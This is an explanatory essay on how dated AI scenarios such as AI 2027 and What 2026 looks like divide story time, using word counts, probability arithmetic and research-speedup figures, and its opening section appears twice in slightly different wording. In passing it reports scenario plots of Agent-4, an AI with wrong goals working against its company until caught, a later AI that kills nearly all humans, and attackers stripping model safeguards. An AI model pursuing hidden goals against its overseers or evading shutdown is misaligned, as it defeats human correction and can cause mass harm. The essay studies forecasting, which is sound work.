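# Time steps and stopping points in dated AI scenarios

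## What a dated AI scenario is, and how it divides time

A dated AI scenario is a story about the future of AI, divided into periods with calendar dates. A section might be labeled "2024" or "May 2027" and describe what AI systems can do by then, which companies and governments control them, and how everyone else reacts. Forecasters write these stories alongside surveys, trend extrapolations and statistical models. Two of the best known have the same lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a blog post he wrote for a writing workshop, covers 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, begins in mid-2025 and has AI systems surpass every human before the end of 2027.

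Dated AI scenarios usually concern superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is the calendar time the passage takes. That time depends on which AI counts as roughly human-level. In the milestone table of *AI 2027*, an AI that can replace the best human coder arrives in March 2027, one that can do the same for all of AI research arrives in August, and superintelligence arrives in December. Takeoff therefore lasts nine months if measured from the coder and four if measured from the researcher. The singularity is the point after which machine intelligence drives change so fast that, on some accounts (the novelist Vernor Vinge's is the classic one), humans can no longer foresee it. It may fall on a different date from superintelligence, because it depends on the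 pace of change and on what people can foresee as well as on what a machine can do.

### Scenarios, probabilities and undated stories

Forecasters usually give an event, a date and a probability, as in "a 30% chance that AI companies employ fewer human researchers in 2030 than in 2026". They can produce fifty such statements without asking whether all fifty fit together in one world. A scenario writer has to ask, but a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, as Kokotajlo acknowledged when Collier (2026) interviewed him about his older scenario in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He regards such a story as a complement to ordinary forecasting, not a substitute.

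The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first period, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

An author who is 90% confident in each of ten periods, assuming the earlier ones are right, should be about 35% confident in the whole scenario. With twenty periods, the figure drops to 12%, and 90% is very generous for a period that contains dozens of separate claims. Dividing a year into twelve months doesn't change the overall probability if it adds no claims. But a monthly heading usually does add a claim, because it commits the author to the month in which something happens.

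Kokotajlo told Collier that scenarios are worth writing because writing a possibility out in full can change one's mind about it in either direction. Each step towards a future that sounded crazy may turn out to make sense, or a future that sounded reasonable may have plot holes that the author cannot fix. Writing also led him to new questions, and he says he only thought to ask what chatbots would come to say about themselves, and who would shape those answers, when he reached that part of the 2021 story.

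Readers can also mistake a scenario's date for its authors' central estimate. *AI 2027* is named for its authors' modal year, the single most likely one, but their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median differ in this way when a distribution has a long tail of later years. Suppose a forecaster puts 5% on some milestone before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years (the numbers are invented). The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028 during the project, that other team members had later medians, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th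 percentile fast scenario", which I take to mean that there is about a one-in-five chance of things going at least this fast.

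## What a dated AI scenario is, and how it divides time

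## What a dated AI scenario is, and how it divides time

A dated AI scenario is a story about the future of AI, divided into periods with calendar dates. A section might be labeled "2024" or "May 2027", and its text describes what AI systems can do by then, which companies and governments control them, and how everyone else reacts. Forecasters write these stories alongside surveys, trend extrapolations and statistical models. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of two of the best known. *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a blog post he wrote for a writing workshop, covers 2022 to 2026. *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, begins in mid-2025 and has AI systems outdoing every human before the end of 2027.

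Dated AI scenarios usually concern superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is the calendar time the transition takes. That time depends on which AI counts as roughly human-level. The milestone table of *AI 2027* has an AI that can replace the best human coder arriving in March 2027, one that can do the same for all of AI research in August, and superintelligence in December. Takeoff therefore lasts nine months if it starts with the AI coder, or four if it starts with the AI researcher. The singularity is the point after which machine intelligence drives change so fast that, on some accounts, including the novelist Vernor Vinge's classic one, humans can no longer foresee it. It need not fall on the same date as superintelligence, since it also depends on the pace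 of change.

### Scenarios, probabilities and undated stories

Forecasters usually make statements like "a 30% chance that AI companies employ fewer human researchers in 2030 than in 2026", which name an event, a date and a probability. A forecaster can make fifty of these without asking whether they all fit together in one world. A scenario's events have to fit together, but a complete story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, as Kokotajlo acknowledged in an interview about his older scenario, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He regards such a story as a complement to ordinary forecasting, not a substitute.

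The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first period, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

An author who is 90% confident in each of ten periods, given all the earlier ones, should be about 35% confident in the whole scenario. With twenty periods the figure drops to 12%, and 90% is very generous for a period that holds dozens of separate claims. Dividing a year into twelve months doesn't lower the scenario's probability unless it adds a claim. In practice a monthly heading usually does add one, because it commits the author to the month in which something happens.

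Kokotajlo told Collier that scenarios are worth writing because spelling out a possibility in full can change one's mind about it in either direction. A future that sounded crazy may turn out to consist of steps that each make sense, or one that sounded reasonable may have plot holes that the author cannot fix. Writing also led him to new questions. He says he only thought to ask what chatbots would come to say about themselves once he reached that part of the 2021 story.

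Readers can easily mistake the date in a scenario for its central estimate. *AI 2027* uses its team's modal year, the single most likely one, while their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ when a distribution has a long tail. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a forecaster puts 5% on some milestone before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 12% on 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2028 during the project, and that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance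 of things going at least this fast.

Undated stories avoid that trouble by committing to less. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo complained that the "tales of doom" by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, give no dates, no durations and hardly any numbers. Literary theorists distinguish absolute dating ("12 November 2012") from relative dating ("five years later"), a distinction that *Time* (Scheffel, Weixler and Werner, 2013) traces to the Russian formalist Boris Tomashevsky. A story with only relative dates can state how long takeoff lasts, but only a story with absolute dates can turn out to be early or late. Kokotajlo had put the American-Chinese fight over chip exports in 2024, so Collier could tell him that he had the right event two years late.

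### Writing forward, one period at a time

In the 2021 post, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then conditioned on it, meaning he treated it as if it had happened, and wrote a history of 2023. He repeated this for each later year. His reason was that most authors start from a known ending and arrange the events to reach it, whereas real events don't follow a planned ending. He meant to continue past 2026 until the story reached the singularity, extinction or utopia, and posted the first five years to get feedback.

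*AI 2027* was written in the same way, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until it reached an ending. All of it was then scrapped, and the process was repeated. *AI 2027* says it was written without a particular ending in mind.

That last claim needs some qualification, because the authors already knew where the first pass had led when they wrote the second. The scenario also has two endings. The authors finished the darker one first, then went back to a branching point and wrote another because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They had at least a rough destination for that branch, which went through several iterations.

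Still, the second pass can repair a weakness of writing forward. Picking the most likely continuation at each step can miss the most likely story. Suppose an investment boom next year has a probability of 60% and a slump 40%. A boom has three equally likely continuations, so each boom story has a probability of 20%. A slump has one continuation with a probability of 90%, so that story has a probability of 36%. An author who picks one step at a time chooses the boom and misses the more likely story. Only someone who has followed both paths further will notice. Kokotajlo's stated standard in 2021 applied to the whole trajectory. He said he knew of no alternative with similar detail that was clearly more plausible.

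Other people have organised the work differently. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* has writers draft a complete story, ask for comments on its realism, and revise it until the complaints subside. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) circulated a plan for the event that led to his own post. Participants at that event were also meant to criticise implausible parts of each other's stories, such as a government that does nothing when it would surely act. A later workshop connected the story to probabilities again. According to *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, participants described the path to superintelligence in five stages. Reviewers then asked themselves what their own median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen the story come true up to a given stage.

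Because each period is conditioned on the ones before it, errors in earlier periods carry over into later ones. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, describes on its *About Us* page a role-playing exercise that begins in the story's April 2027. The organisers chose that month because it is the last period that feels to them anywhere near a robust prediction.

### Story time and length of text

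A time step is the stretch of calendar time covered under one heading. A section headed "2024" is a step of twelve months, and one headed "May 2027" is a step of one month. Time resolution is how fine the steps are, so monthly steps have a higher resolution than yearly ones. The stopping point is the last date or event in the story. None of these determines how much an author writes about a given month. To describe that, it helps to borrow from the theory of the novel.

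Theorists distinguish the time that passes in a story from the time it takes to tell. Because reading speeds vary, they measure the telling in pages. In *Narrative Discourse* (1972), the French critic Gérard Genette defined the speed of a narrative as the duration of the story divided by the length of the text. He found that one part of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* covers about ten years in 140 pages, while the last part takes 150 pages to cover an afternoon party of two or three hours. At the extremes, the novel's speed ranges from about a minute per page to a century per page. Genette doubted that a narrative with constant speed could exist outside a laboratory.

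For AI scenarios, it is convenient to use the inverse of Genette's speed, text density, measured in words per month of story time. This avoids confusing two meanings of "speed", since a passage with high text density is slow in Genette's sense but may describe a very fast takeoff.

The rest of this section uses an invented trajectory. In 2030 and 2031, AI systems take over more and more programming. In April 2032, a laboratory has an AI that matches its human researchers. By October 2032, the laboratory has superintelligence. In 2033 and 2034, the new systems build factories, and governments argue about treaties.

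In a scene, story time and text run, by convention, at the same pace, as in this example: "It is ten past two on a night in June 2032. The last engineer on shift opens the results folder, finds four thousand new experiments since dinner, reads one title and shuts her laptop." In a summary, the text is much shorter than the events: "From April to October the laboratory hands its research over to the AI, group by group, and two rivals follow." An ellipsis skips time altogether. For example, a section headed "March 2032" ends with the AI as a promising assistant, and the next, headed "November 2032", opens with superintelligence in charge of the laboratory, so the text skips the whole takeoff. Summary and ellipsis are both forms of narrative compression, which means telling a long or eventful stretch in little text. *Narrative Time*, a set of teaching notes on Genette's scheme, adds that readers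 do not notice most ellipses.

Kokotajlo's two scenarios are mostly summary. Even when Chinese agents steal the leading AI model in *AI 2027*, in an operation whose active part takes under two hours, the main story covers the theft in only a few sentences. The scenario also has many explanatory boxes, for example on why the authors' uncertainty grows after 2026. No story time passes in these boxes. Genette's fourth term, the pause, is for text without story time, but he reserved it for description and did not count an author's commentary as narrative at all. Anyone who measures text density has to decide whether to count the boxes.

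Headings are also only an approximate guide to story time. The April 2027 section of *AI 2027* describes what the fictional company learns about a new model "after months of testing", although the model first appeared in March. Genette found the same in Proust, whose chapter divisions mostly don't match the breaks in the story.

### Three choices on one trajectory

After deciding what happens, an author still has to choose the length of each step, the amount of text per step, and the last date. The table applies different choices to the same invented trajectory, so takeoff runs from April to October 2032 in every row.

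| Version | Steps | Words per step | Last date | Total words | Words per month in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five years | 1,200 | December 2034 | 6,000 | 100 |
| B | 2032 in months, other years whole | 1,200 | December 2034 | 19,200 | 1,200 |
| C | 2032 in months, other years whole | 100 per month, 1,200 per year | December 2034 | 6,000 | 100 |
| D | five years | 4,800 for 2032, 1,200 for the others | December 2034 | 9,600 | 400 |
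| E | three years | 1,200 | December 2032 | 3,600 | 100 |

A and B differ only in step length. Text density is words per step divided by months per step, so in 2032 it is twelve times as high in B as in A. C has the same short steps as B but less text under each, so its 2032 has twelve headings but the same number of words and the same density as A. D has yearly headings like A but four times as much text for 2032. E is A without its last two years.

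Only the choice of last date can remove information about takeoff itself. If E had ended in June 2032, two months into the takeoff, the imagined trajectory would be the same, but readers could not tell from the text whether superintelligence was four months or ten years away.

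## Step lengths and text lengths in published scenarios

Published scenarios can rarely be compared as cleanly as the invented versions above, because each team chooses its own events as well as its own headings. *AI 2027* comes closest, since its two endings have the same authors and follow the same earlier events but divide 2028 differently.

### Periods and headings

*What 2026 looks like* has the simplest layout, with one heading for each of five calendar years. *AI 2027* begins with steps of a third of a year ("Mid 2025", "Late 2025", "Early 2026" and so on), switches to single months in January 2027, and then to whole years near the end.

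The date of that second switch, from monthly to yearly headings, depends on the ending. The AI Futures Project's two endings split in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that the company's safety team suspects of working against it. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using it. The monthly headings stop after December 2027, and 2028, 2029 and 2030 get one heading each. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model whose reasoning humans can read. The monthly headings continue until November 2028, and only 2029 and 2030 get a single heading each.

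The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers planning under uncertainty. Its five scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and each has two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call the storylines "year-by-year" in *Advanced AI*, which contains the full narratives, but the headings cover periods of different lengths. In Plateau, the scenario where AI runs into technical limits, one heading covers only late 2027 and another runs from mid-2027 to early 2029. Neighbouring periods also overlap slightly, with one ending in "early 2026" and the next starting then.

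The newest of the main scenarios, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they do this through a slower research timeline, more transparency from AI labs, and power spread across more companies and countries. Timewell's explainer describes the plan as a 90-page PDF that tells its story year by year from 2027 to 2040.

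| Scenario | Published | Periods, in order |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | 5 single years (2022 to 2026) |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | April 2025 | 5 thirds of a year (mid-2025 to late 2026), 12 single months (2027), 3 single years (2028 to 2030) |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | 5 thirds of a year (mid-2025 to late 2026), 23 single months (January 2027 to November 2028), 2 single years (2029 and 2030) |
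| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau, ending A | July 2025 | Mid-2025 to early 2026, early 2026 to mid-2027, mid-2027 to early 2029 |
| Centre for Future Generations, Plateau, ending B | July 2025 | The same first two periods, then mid- to late 2027, late 2027, late 2027 to early 2028, early to mid-2028, mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | July 2026 | 14 single years (2027 to 2040) |

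The AI Futures Project therefore used months for a takeoff that lasts less than a year and years for a future in which governments hold superintelligence back. That fits the idea that steps shrink when AI research speeds up, but the two Plateau endings show that steps can also shrink without a takeoff. In ending A, a huge training run disappoints, AI stocks fall, and people carry on using the products they have. Centre for Future Generations covers this under one heading, in about 380 words. In ending B, the same training run succeeds, another company releases a comparable model with safeguards against misuse, a research collective strips the safeguards off, and hackers overwhelm smaller companies and municipal governments. Ending B covers nearly the same stretch of time but has five headings and about 750 words. The order of events matters more in ending B, where the hacking wave can't start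 until someone has removed the safeguards, than in ending A, where the events of 2028 could be reordered with very little effect.

A single yearly step can also cover a great deal of change. A reader commenting below the announcement of Plan A quoted a footnote about economic growth in the 2030s. The wording is garbled ("200x orders of magnitude"), but it probably means that world GDP grows about 200-fold over the decade. That is an average of about 70% a year, so the scenario's world economy would grow more in one yearly step than the real one does in a decade.

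### Counting words in *AI 2027*

Literary historians have made similar measurements for novels. For Ted Underwood's *Why Literary Time Is Measured in Minutes* (2018), readers estimated how much story time passed in each of a set of passages of about 250 words. The average has been shrinking since the early eighteenth century and can now sensibly be measured in minutes. Underwood needed readers because novels seldom give the date at the end of a paragraph. A dated scenario has dates in its headings, so dividing the number of words by the number of months is enough.

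The count below covers *AI 2027* with the race ending and excludes headings, chart labels and footnotes. "Early", "mid" and "late" stand for four months each, so the periods from mid-2025 to late 2026 add up to 20 months. October 2027 includes the text before and after the vote. The count is approximate because it was done by hand.

| Period | Story months | Words of story | Words per month | Words with boxes | Words per month with boxes |
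|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to late 2026 | 20 | 1,900 | 96 | 2,700 | 136 |
| 2027 | 12 | 6,600 | 546 | 13,000 | 1,100 |
| 2028 to 2030 | 36 | 1,400 | 39 | 2,300 | 63 |

Without the boxes, the year 2027 takes up 18% of the time covered in *AI 2027* and two-thirds of its text. Text density rises almost sixfold at the start of 2027 and falls to a fourteenth of that level after the year ends. By Underwood's measure, 250 words cover about eleven weeks before 2027, two weeks during it, and more than six months after it. Even the densest part of the scenario covers far more time per word than a modern novel does.

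Most of the variation comes from the length of the steps. The average heading has about 380 words under it in the first period, 550 in 2027, and 470 from 2028 to 2030. These averages are fairly close together, while the steps themselves last four months, one month and twelve months. The rise at the start of 2027 breaks down as follows:

546 / 96 ≈ 5.7 ≈ 4 (shorter steps) × 1.4 (more words per step)

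For the later fall, the step length contributes a factor of 12 and the words per step a factor of only 1.2. *AI 2027* is therefore close to version B of the invented trajectory, which has equal text under every heading. We can't tell from the count which choice came first. The authors may have chosen monthly steps and then written about a page for each, or they may have had thousands of words to say about 2027 and divided them into months to keep them readable.

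Word counts vary a lot from month to month, which the averages don't show. The table lists word counts for some months of 2027 alongside the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it.

| Month of 2027 | Multiplier in the story | Words of story |
|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 405 |
| March | 4 | 295 |
| June | 10 | 210 |
| August | 25 | 945 |
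| September | 50 | 860 |

The text gets shorter as research accelerates from January to June, and then more than quadruples. June has the fewest words of any month in 2027, although its heading is "Self-improving AI" and the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress in that month. The long August section is mostly about politics, including the President's worries, contingency plans in Washington and Beijing, and what an AI arms control treaty might look like. The September section also needs room to explain how Agent-4 comes to have the wrong goals and how it gets caught. So a faster pace of research may explain why 2027 has monthly headings, but it doesn't explain the length of the text under each one.

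### The explanatory boxes

With the boxes included, the text density for 2027 is eight times that of the first period, instead of about six times. March 2027 is the extreme case, with about 295 words of story and roughly 1,400 words of boxes, which explain two training techniques and the forecast of an AI that can replace the best human coder.

It makes sense to count boxes separately. The print edition of *AI 2027* moves them to appendices, which shortens the main text without changing its events or steps. Many boxes also cover times other than the month in whose section they appear. One of the March boxes describes "neuralese", a way for an AI to reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Part of it explains why, to the authors' knowledge, leading companies had not yet used the idea in their best models when the scenario came out in 2025.

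Another box, of more than 500 words, covers how fast a robot economy could double in size and appears in both endings. In the race ending, it falls under the whole of 2028 and adds fewer than 50 words per month. In the slowdown ending, it falls under February 2028 alone and adds all its words to that month. The same text therefore makes the slowdown ending look about ten times as detailed as the race ending, so the figures in the rest of this section exclude the boxes.

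### Detail and distance

*AI 2027* has less than a fifth as much text per month on its first 20 months as on the following year, although it describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows". The earlier forecast is more grounded because it could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research in the story, which makes the trends much harder to predict, and the scenario becomes vaguer after 2027.

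So they had less confidence in the most detailed part of the story. They estimate that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. If it were five times slower, the events from January to October would take more than four years. A heading like "June 2027" is therefore much more precise than the forecast behind it.

Nearness to the date of writing doesn't explain the text lengths in *What 2026 looks like* either. Every step is a year, but the entries for 2022 and 2023 have about 330 words each, the one for 2024 has over 1,000, and the one for 2025 has about 600. More than half of the 2024 entry is about propaganda, censorship and chatbots that nudge people towards certain opinions. It describes no leap in AI, since companies train nothing substantially bigger than before and the hype begins to fade. The entry is long because Kokotajlo had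 reached a subject he wanted to think through.

The clearest evidence comes from 2028 in the two endings of *AI 2027*, since both versions of that year are equally far from the date of writing. The race ending covers the year in about 620 words, or 52 per month. The slowdown ending has about 2,800 words for January to November alone, or roughly 255 per month. The arrival of superintelligence doesn't fully explain the difference. In the race ending, it arrives in December 2027 and the yearly steps begin right afterwards. In the slowdown ending, it arrives in April 2028, but seven more monthly headings follow. Those months include a public release, a summit, secret bargaining between the American and Chinese AIs, a treaty and a presidential election. Several of these are human political events, whose dates don't depend on how fast the AIs think.

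Some of those monthly headings have little text under them. November 2028 has three sentences, totaling 31 words. The next heading, "2029", covers twelve months in about 375 words, or about 31 words per month. The headings switch from months to years at this point, but the number of words per month hardly changes.

A low word count can also mean that the authors left things out on purpose. A footnote in the print edition of *AI 2027* says the authors expect the company to release new models more often than every eight months, but skip the incremental releases for brevity. Including them would have made the early part of the story denser. In the race ending, the 2028 section opens mid-year, by which time a century has passed within the collective of AI copies that now runs the company. The story includes almost nothing about what the AIs did in that century, so anyone who judged by word count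 how much had happened would think the half-year was quiet.

The number of words per month in the last period also depends on where the period ends. It is headed "2030", but its final paragraph continues to 2035. Extending the period from the end of 2030 to the end of 2035 would lower the figure from 39 words per month to about 15.

The most important events do not get the most text. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, about 70 words cover the events of mid-2030, when the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, sends drones after the survivors and scans the brains of the dead. The August 2027 section spends almost 90 words on a paragraph in which a few officials draw up a plan in case an AI goes rogue, which they consider unlikely.

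## Why the steps get shorter as AI research speeds up

In *AI 2027*, the switch from four-month to one-month headings accounts for most of the rise in text density at the start of 2027. The steps get shorter as AI research in the story speeds up and more happens each month, but the speedup doesn't fully explain the change. By the scenario's own numbers, the steps shrink before research is fast enough to account for it, and later in 2027 they don't shrink nearly as much as the speedup would predict.

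### The AI R&D progress multiplier

In early 2026, OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the race, has an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, which means it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. By the end of 2026, its best model can double the pace. The multiplier then rises from 3 in January 2027 to 50 in September.

Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to turn computing power ("compute") into capable AI. AI 2027 estimates that it makes up about half of current AI progress, with the rest coming from more compute, and the multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half. The multiplier also accounts for the time that experiments take to run, so it can be much smaller than the AIs' own speedup. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times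 faster, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, use a thought experiment to estimate how much limited compute slows research. Suppose everyone at the company works 30 times faster with no more compute than before. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute for every hour of work. Based on informal polls of AI researchers, they guess that this would cut progress per hour of work to about 22% of normal, so the company would progress about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22). They raise this estimate because the AIs would be more numerous and all as good as the best human researcher, lower it because identical copies share blind spots, and arrive at a speedup of 26 times.

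A survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave them an adjusted figure of 24. A third method, multiplying the speedups from each way AI could save time, gave 417, which they discounted because it felt too high. So the 25 in the August entry depends on small polls and a lot of judgment, as they acknowledged in a disclaimer added later.

Even with a high multiplier, fast progress may not last long. *AI 2027* gives the example of an AI whose training cost halves every year through ordinary human research. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the researchers ran out of improvements. They would have made five to ten years of progress at the human rate in 18 to 37 days.

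### From years of human research to months on the calendar

Kokotajlo and Lifland date the milestones after the superhuman coder by first estimating how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra compute. They then simulate how quickly the work would go as the multiplier rises. All their dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

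| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% range) | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
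| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

The story itself uses a multiplier of 4 for the superhuman coder. The other three figures also appear in the summary of AI 2027.

The conversion is easy to reproduce if the multiplier grows by a constant percentage for each year's worth of human research completed. If that research would take humans H years, and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂ along the way, then

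calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The 19 years between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher shrink to 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years, or three and a half months. The 95 years after that shrink to about 0.16 years, or two months. Both match the simulation's medians. For the first gap, the formula gives nearly five months but the simulation gives about three and a half, partly because there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

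Adding the three simulated medians gives about nine months, which is how long takeoff lasts in the scenario. But when the slow outcomes are very slow, the median for the total can be longer than the sum of the medians, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole takeoff is about a year. The scenario therefore reaches superintelligence four months earlier than the median in the forecast it is based on.

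The gaps get longer in human years because each further improvement in the AI takes more research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years of research produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more produce one as good as the best, so cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5. By their definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, measured in doublings of skill, so cumulative research has to grow by 1.5 twice more. The total is then 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years, which makes the last step about 19 years long. The timing of the later milestones is very sensitive to guesses like these. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the last step would take 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years.

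### Equal progress per step

A human-pace month is the algorithmic progress that human researchers without AI help would make in one month. A step that lasts D months at a multiplier of m therefore holds m × D human-pace months. If an author wants every step to hold the same amount of progress, c, the length of each step has to be

D = c / m

The heading "Early 2026" covers four months at a multiplier of 1.5, so it contains 6 months of research at human pace. The table shows how long later steps would have to be to contain the same amount, assuming a constant multiplier within each period and 30-day months.

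| Period | Multiplier | Human-pace months under the actual heading | Step with equal algorithmic progress | Step with equal total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 months | 4 months |
| January 2027 | 3 | 3 | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| March 2027 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| June 2027 | 10 | 10 | 18 days | 27 days |
| August 2027 | 25 | 25 | 7 days | 12 days |
| September 2027 | 50 | 50 | under 4 days | 6 days |

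The last column accounts for compute, which keeps growing at its normal speed while algorithmic progress speeds up. If each normally contributes half of AI progress, total progress runs at (1 + m)/2 times its normal speed. At a multiplier of 10 this is 5.5, which fits the scenario's figure of about 5 for June. "Early 2026" then covers four months at 1.25 times normal speed, or five months of normal progress, and later steps don't have to shrink as much.

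*AI 2027* switches to monthly headings earlier than the research speedup justifies, whether or not compute growth is counted. Research is only twice as fast in January 2027 as in early 2026, but the headings are four times as frequent, so January contains half as much algorithmic progress as "Early 2026". Monthly steps are about the right length in June if compute growth is counted, and somewhat earlier if it isn't. After that they are too long. September contains 50 months of research at the human pace and would need eight headings to match the progress per heading in "Early 2026". At the 2,000-fold speedup that goes with superintelligence, each heading would cover about two hours.

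Nobody would want to read that scenario, and it might not be any more informative, because a human-pace month measures research, and each one improves the AI less as research gets harder. Monthly headings are fine enough if we count milestones instead, because each milestone falls in a separate section. In the story, the superhuman researcher arrives five months after the superhuman coder, the superintelligent researcher three months after that, and superintelligence a month later. Monthly headings would become too coarse only if the next advance took less than a month.

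### Doubling times that keep falling

The multiplier is hard to observe, so it helps to compare it with a measured quantity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability (usually 50% or 80%). Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. *AI 2027* cited METR's finding that the horizon for coding tasks had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024.

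At 89 days per doubling, a four-month step covers about 1.3 doublings and a one-month step about a third of one. If the doubling time stayed at 89 days, steps of equal length would always cover the same number of doublings, so the case for shorter steps depends on the doubling time continuing to fall. METR's estimates do fall across three periods, but those periods overlap, and a single change of pace around 2024 would have produced the same pattern.

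More data may not settle this soon. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and one model had already reached at least that level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that researchers strongly disagree about how far the trend will bend upwards, and that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an AI that fully automates coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

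Suppose the doubling time does keep falling, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure, but a modest one). If the first takes four months, the total time for all later ones is still finite:

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months. The first 35 take 39 months, and all the rest happen in the fortieth. A scenario that covers a fixed number of doublings under each heading would need infinitely many headings to reach the end of month 40, while one with monthly headings would have to put infinitely many doublings under the last heading.

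No real machine becomes infinitely capable in month 40. An infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI passes the reliability threshold on tasks of any length, and algorithms have limits that the formula ignores. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* nevertheless analyses the importance of the curve's shape in an appendix. Under any trend of this kind, a writer has to fit more and more progress into each step, skip part of the story, or stop before the last doublings.

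### Human decisions as a rival explanation

When human decisions come close together, a writer also needs short steps to keep them in order, so research speed may not be the main reason for monthly steps. Three entries from 2027 are a good test of this because they are mostly about people.

In the May entry, the President has seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. His advisers agree that human-level AI is probably close but disagree about what to do, and OpenBrain's staff get two months to obtain security clearances. These events could be part of the April or June entry without confusing anyone, and the clearance deadline falls outside May. The entry also introduces no new model or multiplier. Neither explanation gives much reason for a separate May entry, which probably exists because AI 2027 was already proceeding month by month.

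The August entry has more decisions. The White House tightens chip export controls, wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, and prepares to give OpenBrain other companies' data centers if America's lead is at risk. The Pentagon gets orders to plan attacks on Chinese data centers, while Chinese officials discuss another theft or a move against Taiwan. Most of these could happen in a different order, but they happen in August because of the speed of research. Officials had easily dismissed a doubling or tripling of research speed, but they can't dismiss a 25-fold increase. China's multiplier is 10, and its AI is two months behind. At OpenBrain's August pace, a two-month lead equals 50 months of research at human pace, which is why both governments now consider extreme measures.

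October fits the rival explanation best. A whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4, Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits, and the government sets up an oversight committee, which then hears the case for shutting Agent-4 down. The order matters because the committee exists partly as a result of the leak, and a yearly heading would have obscured that. But research speed still determines how soon the committee has to decide. The researchers who want to stop using Agent-4 argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and their opponents reply that China is only two months behind. With research at its 2025 pace, the same committee could have taken half a year to decide.

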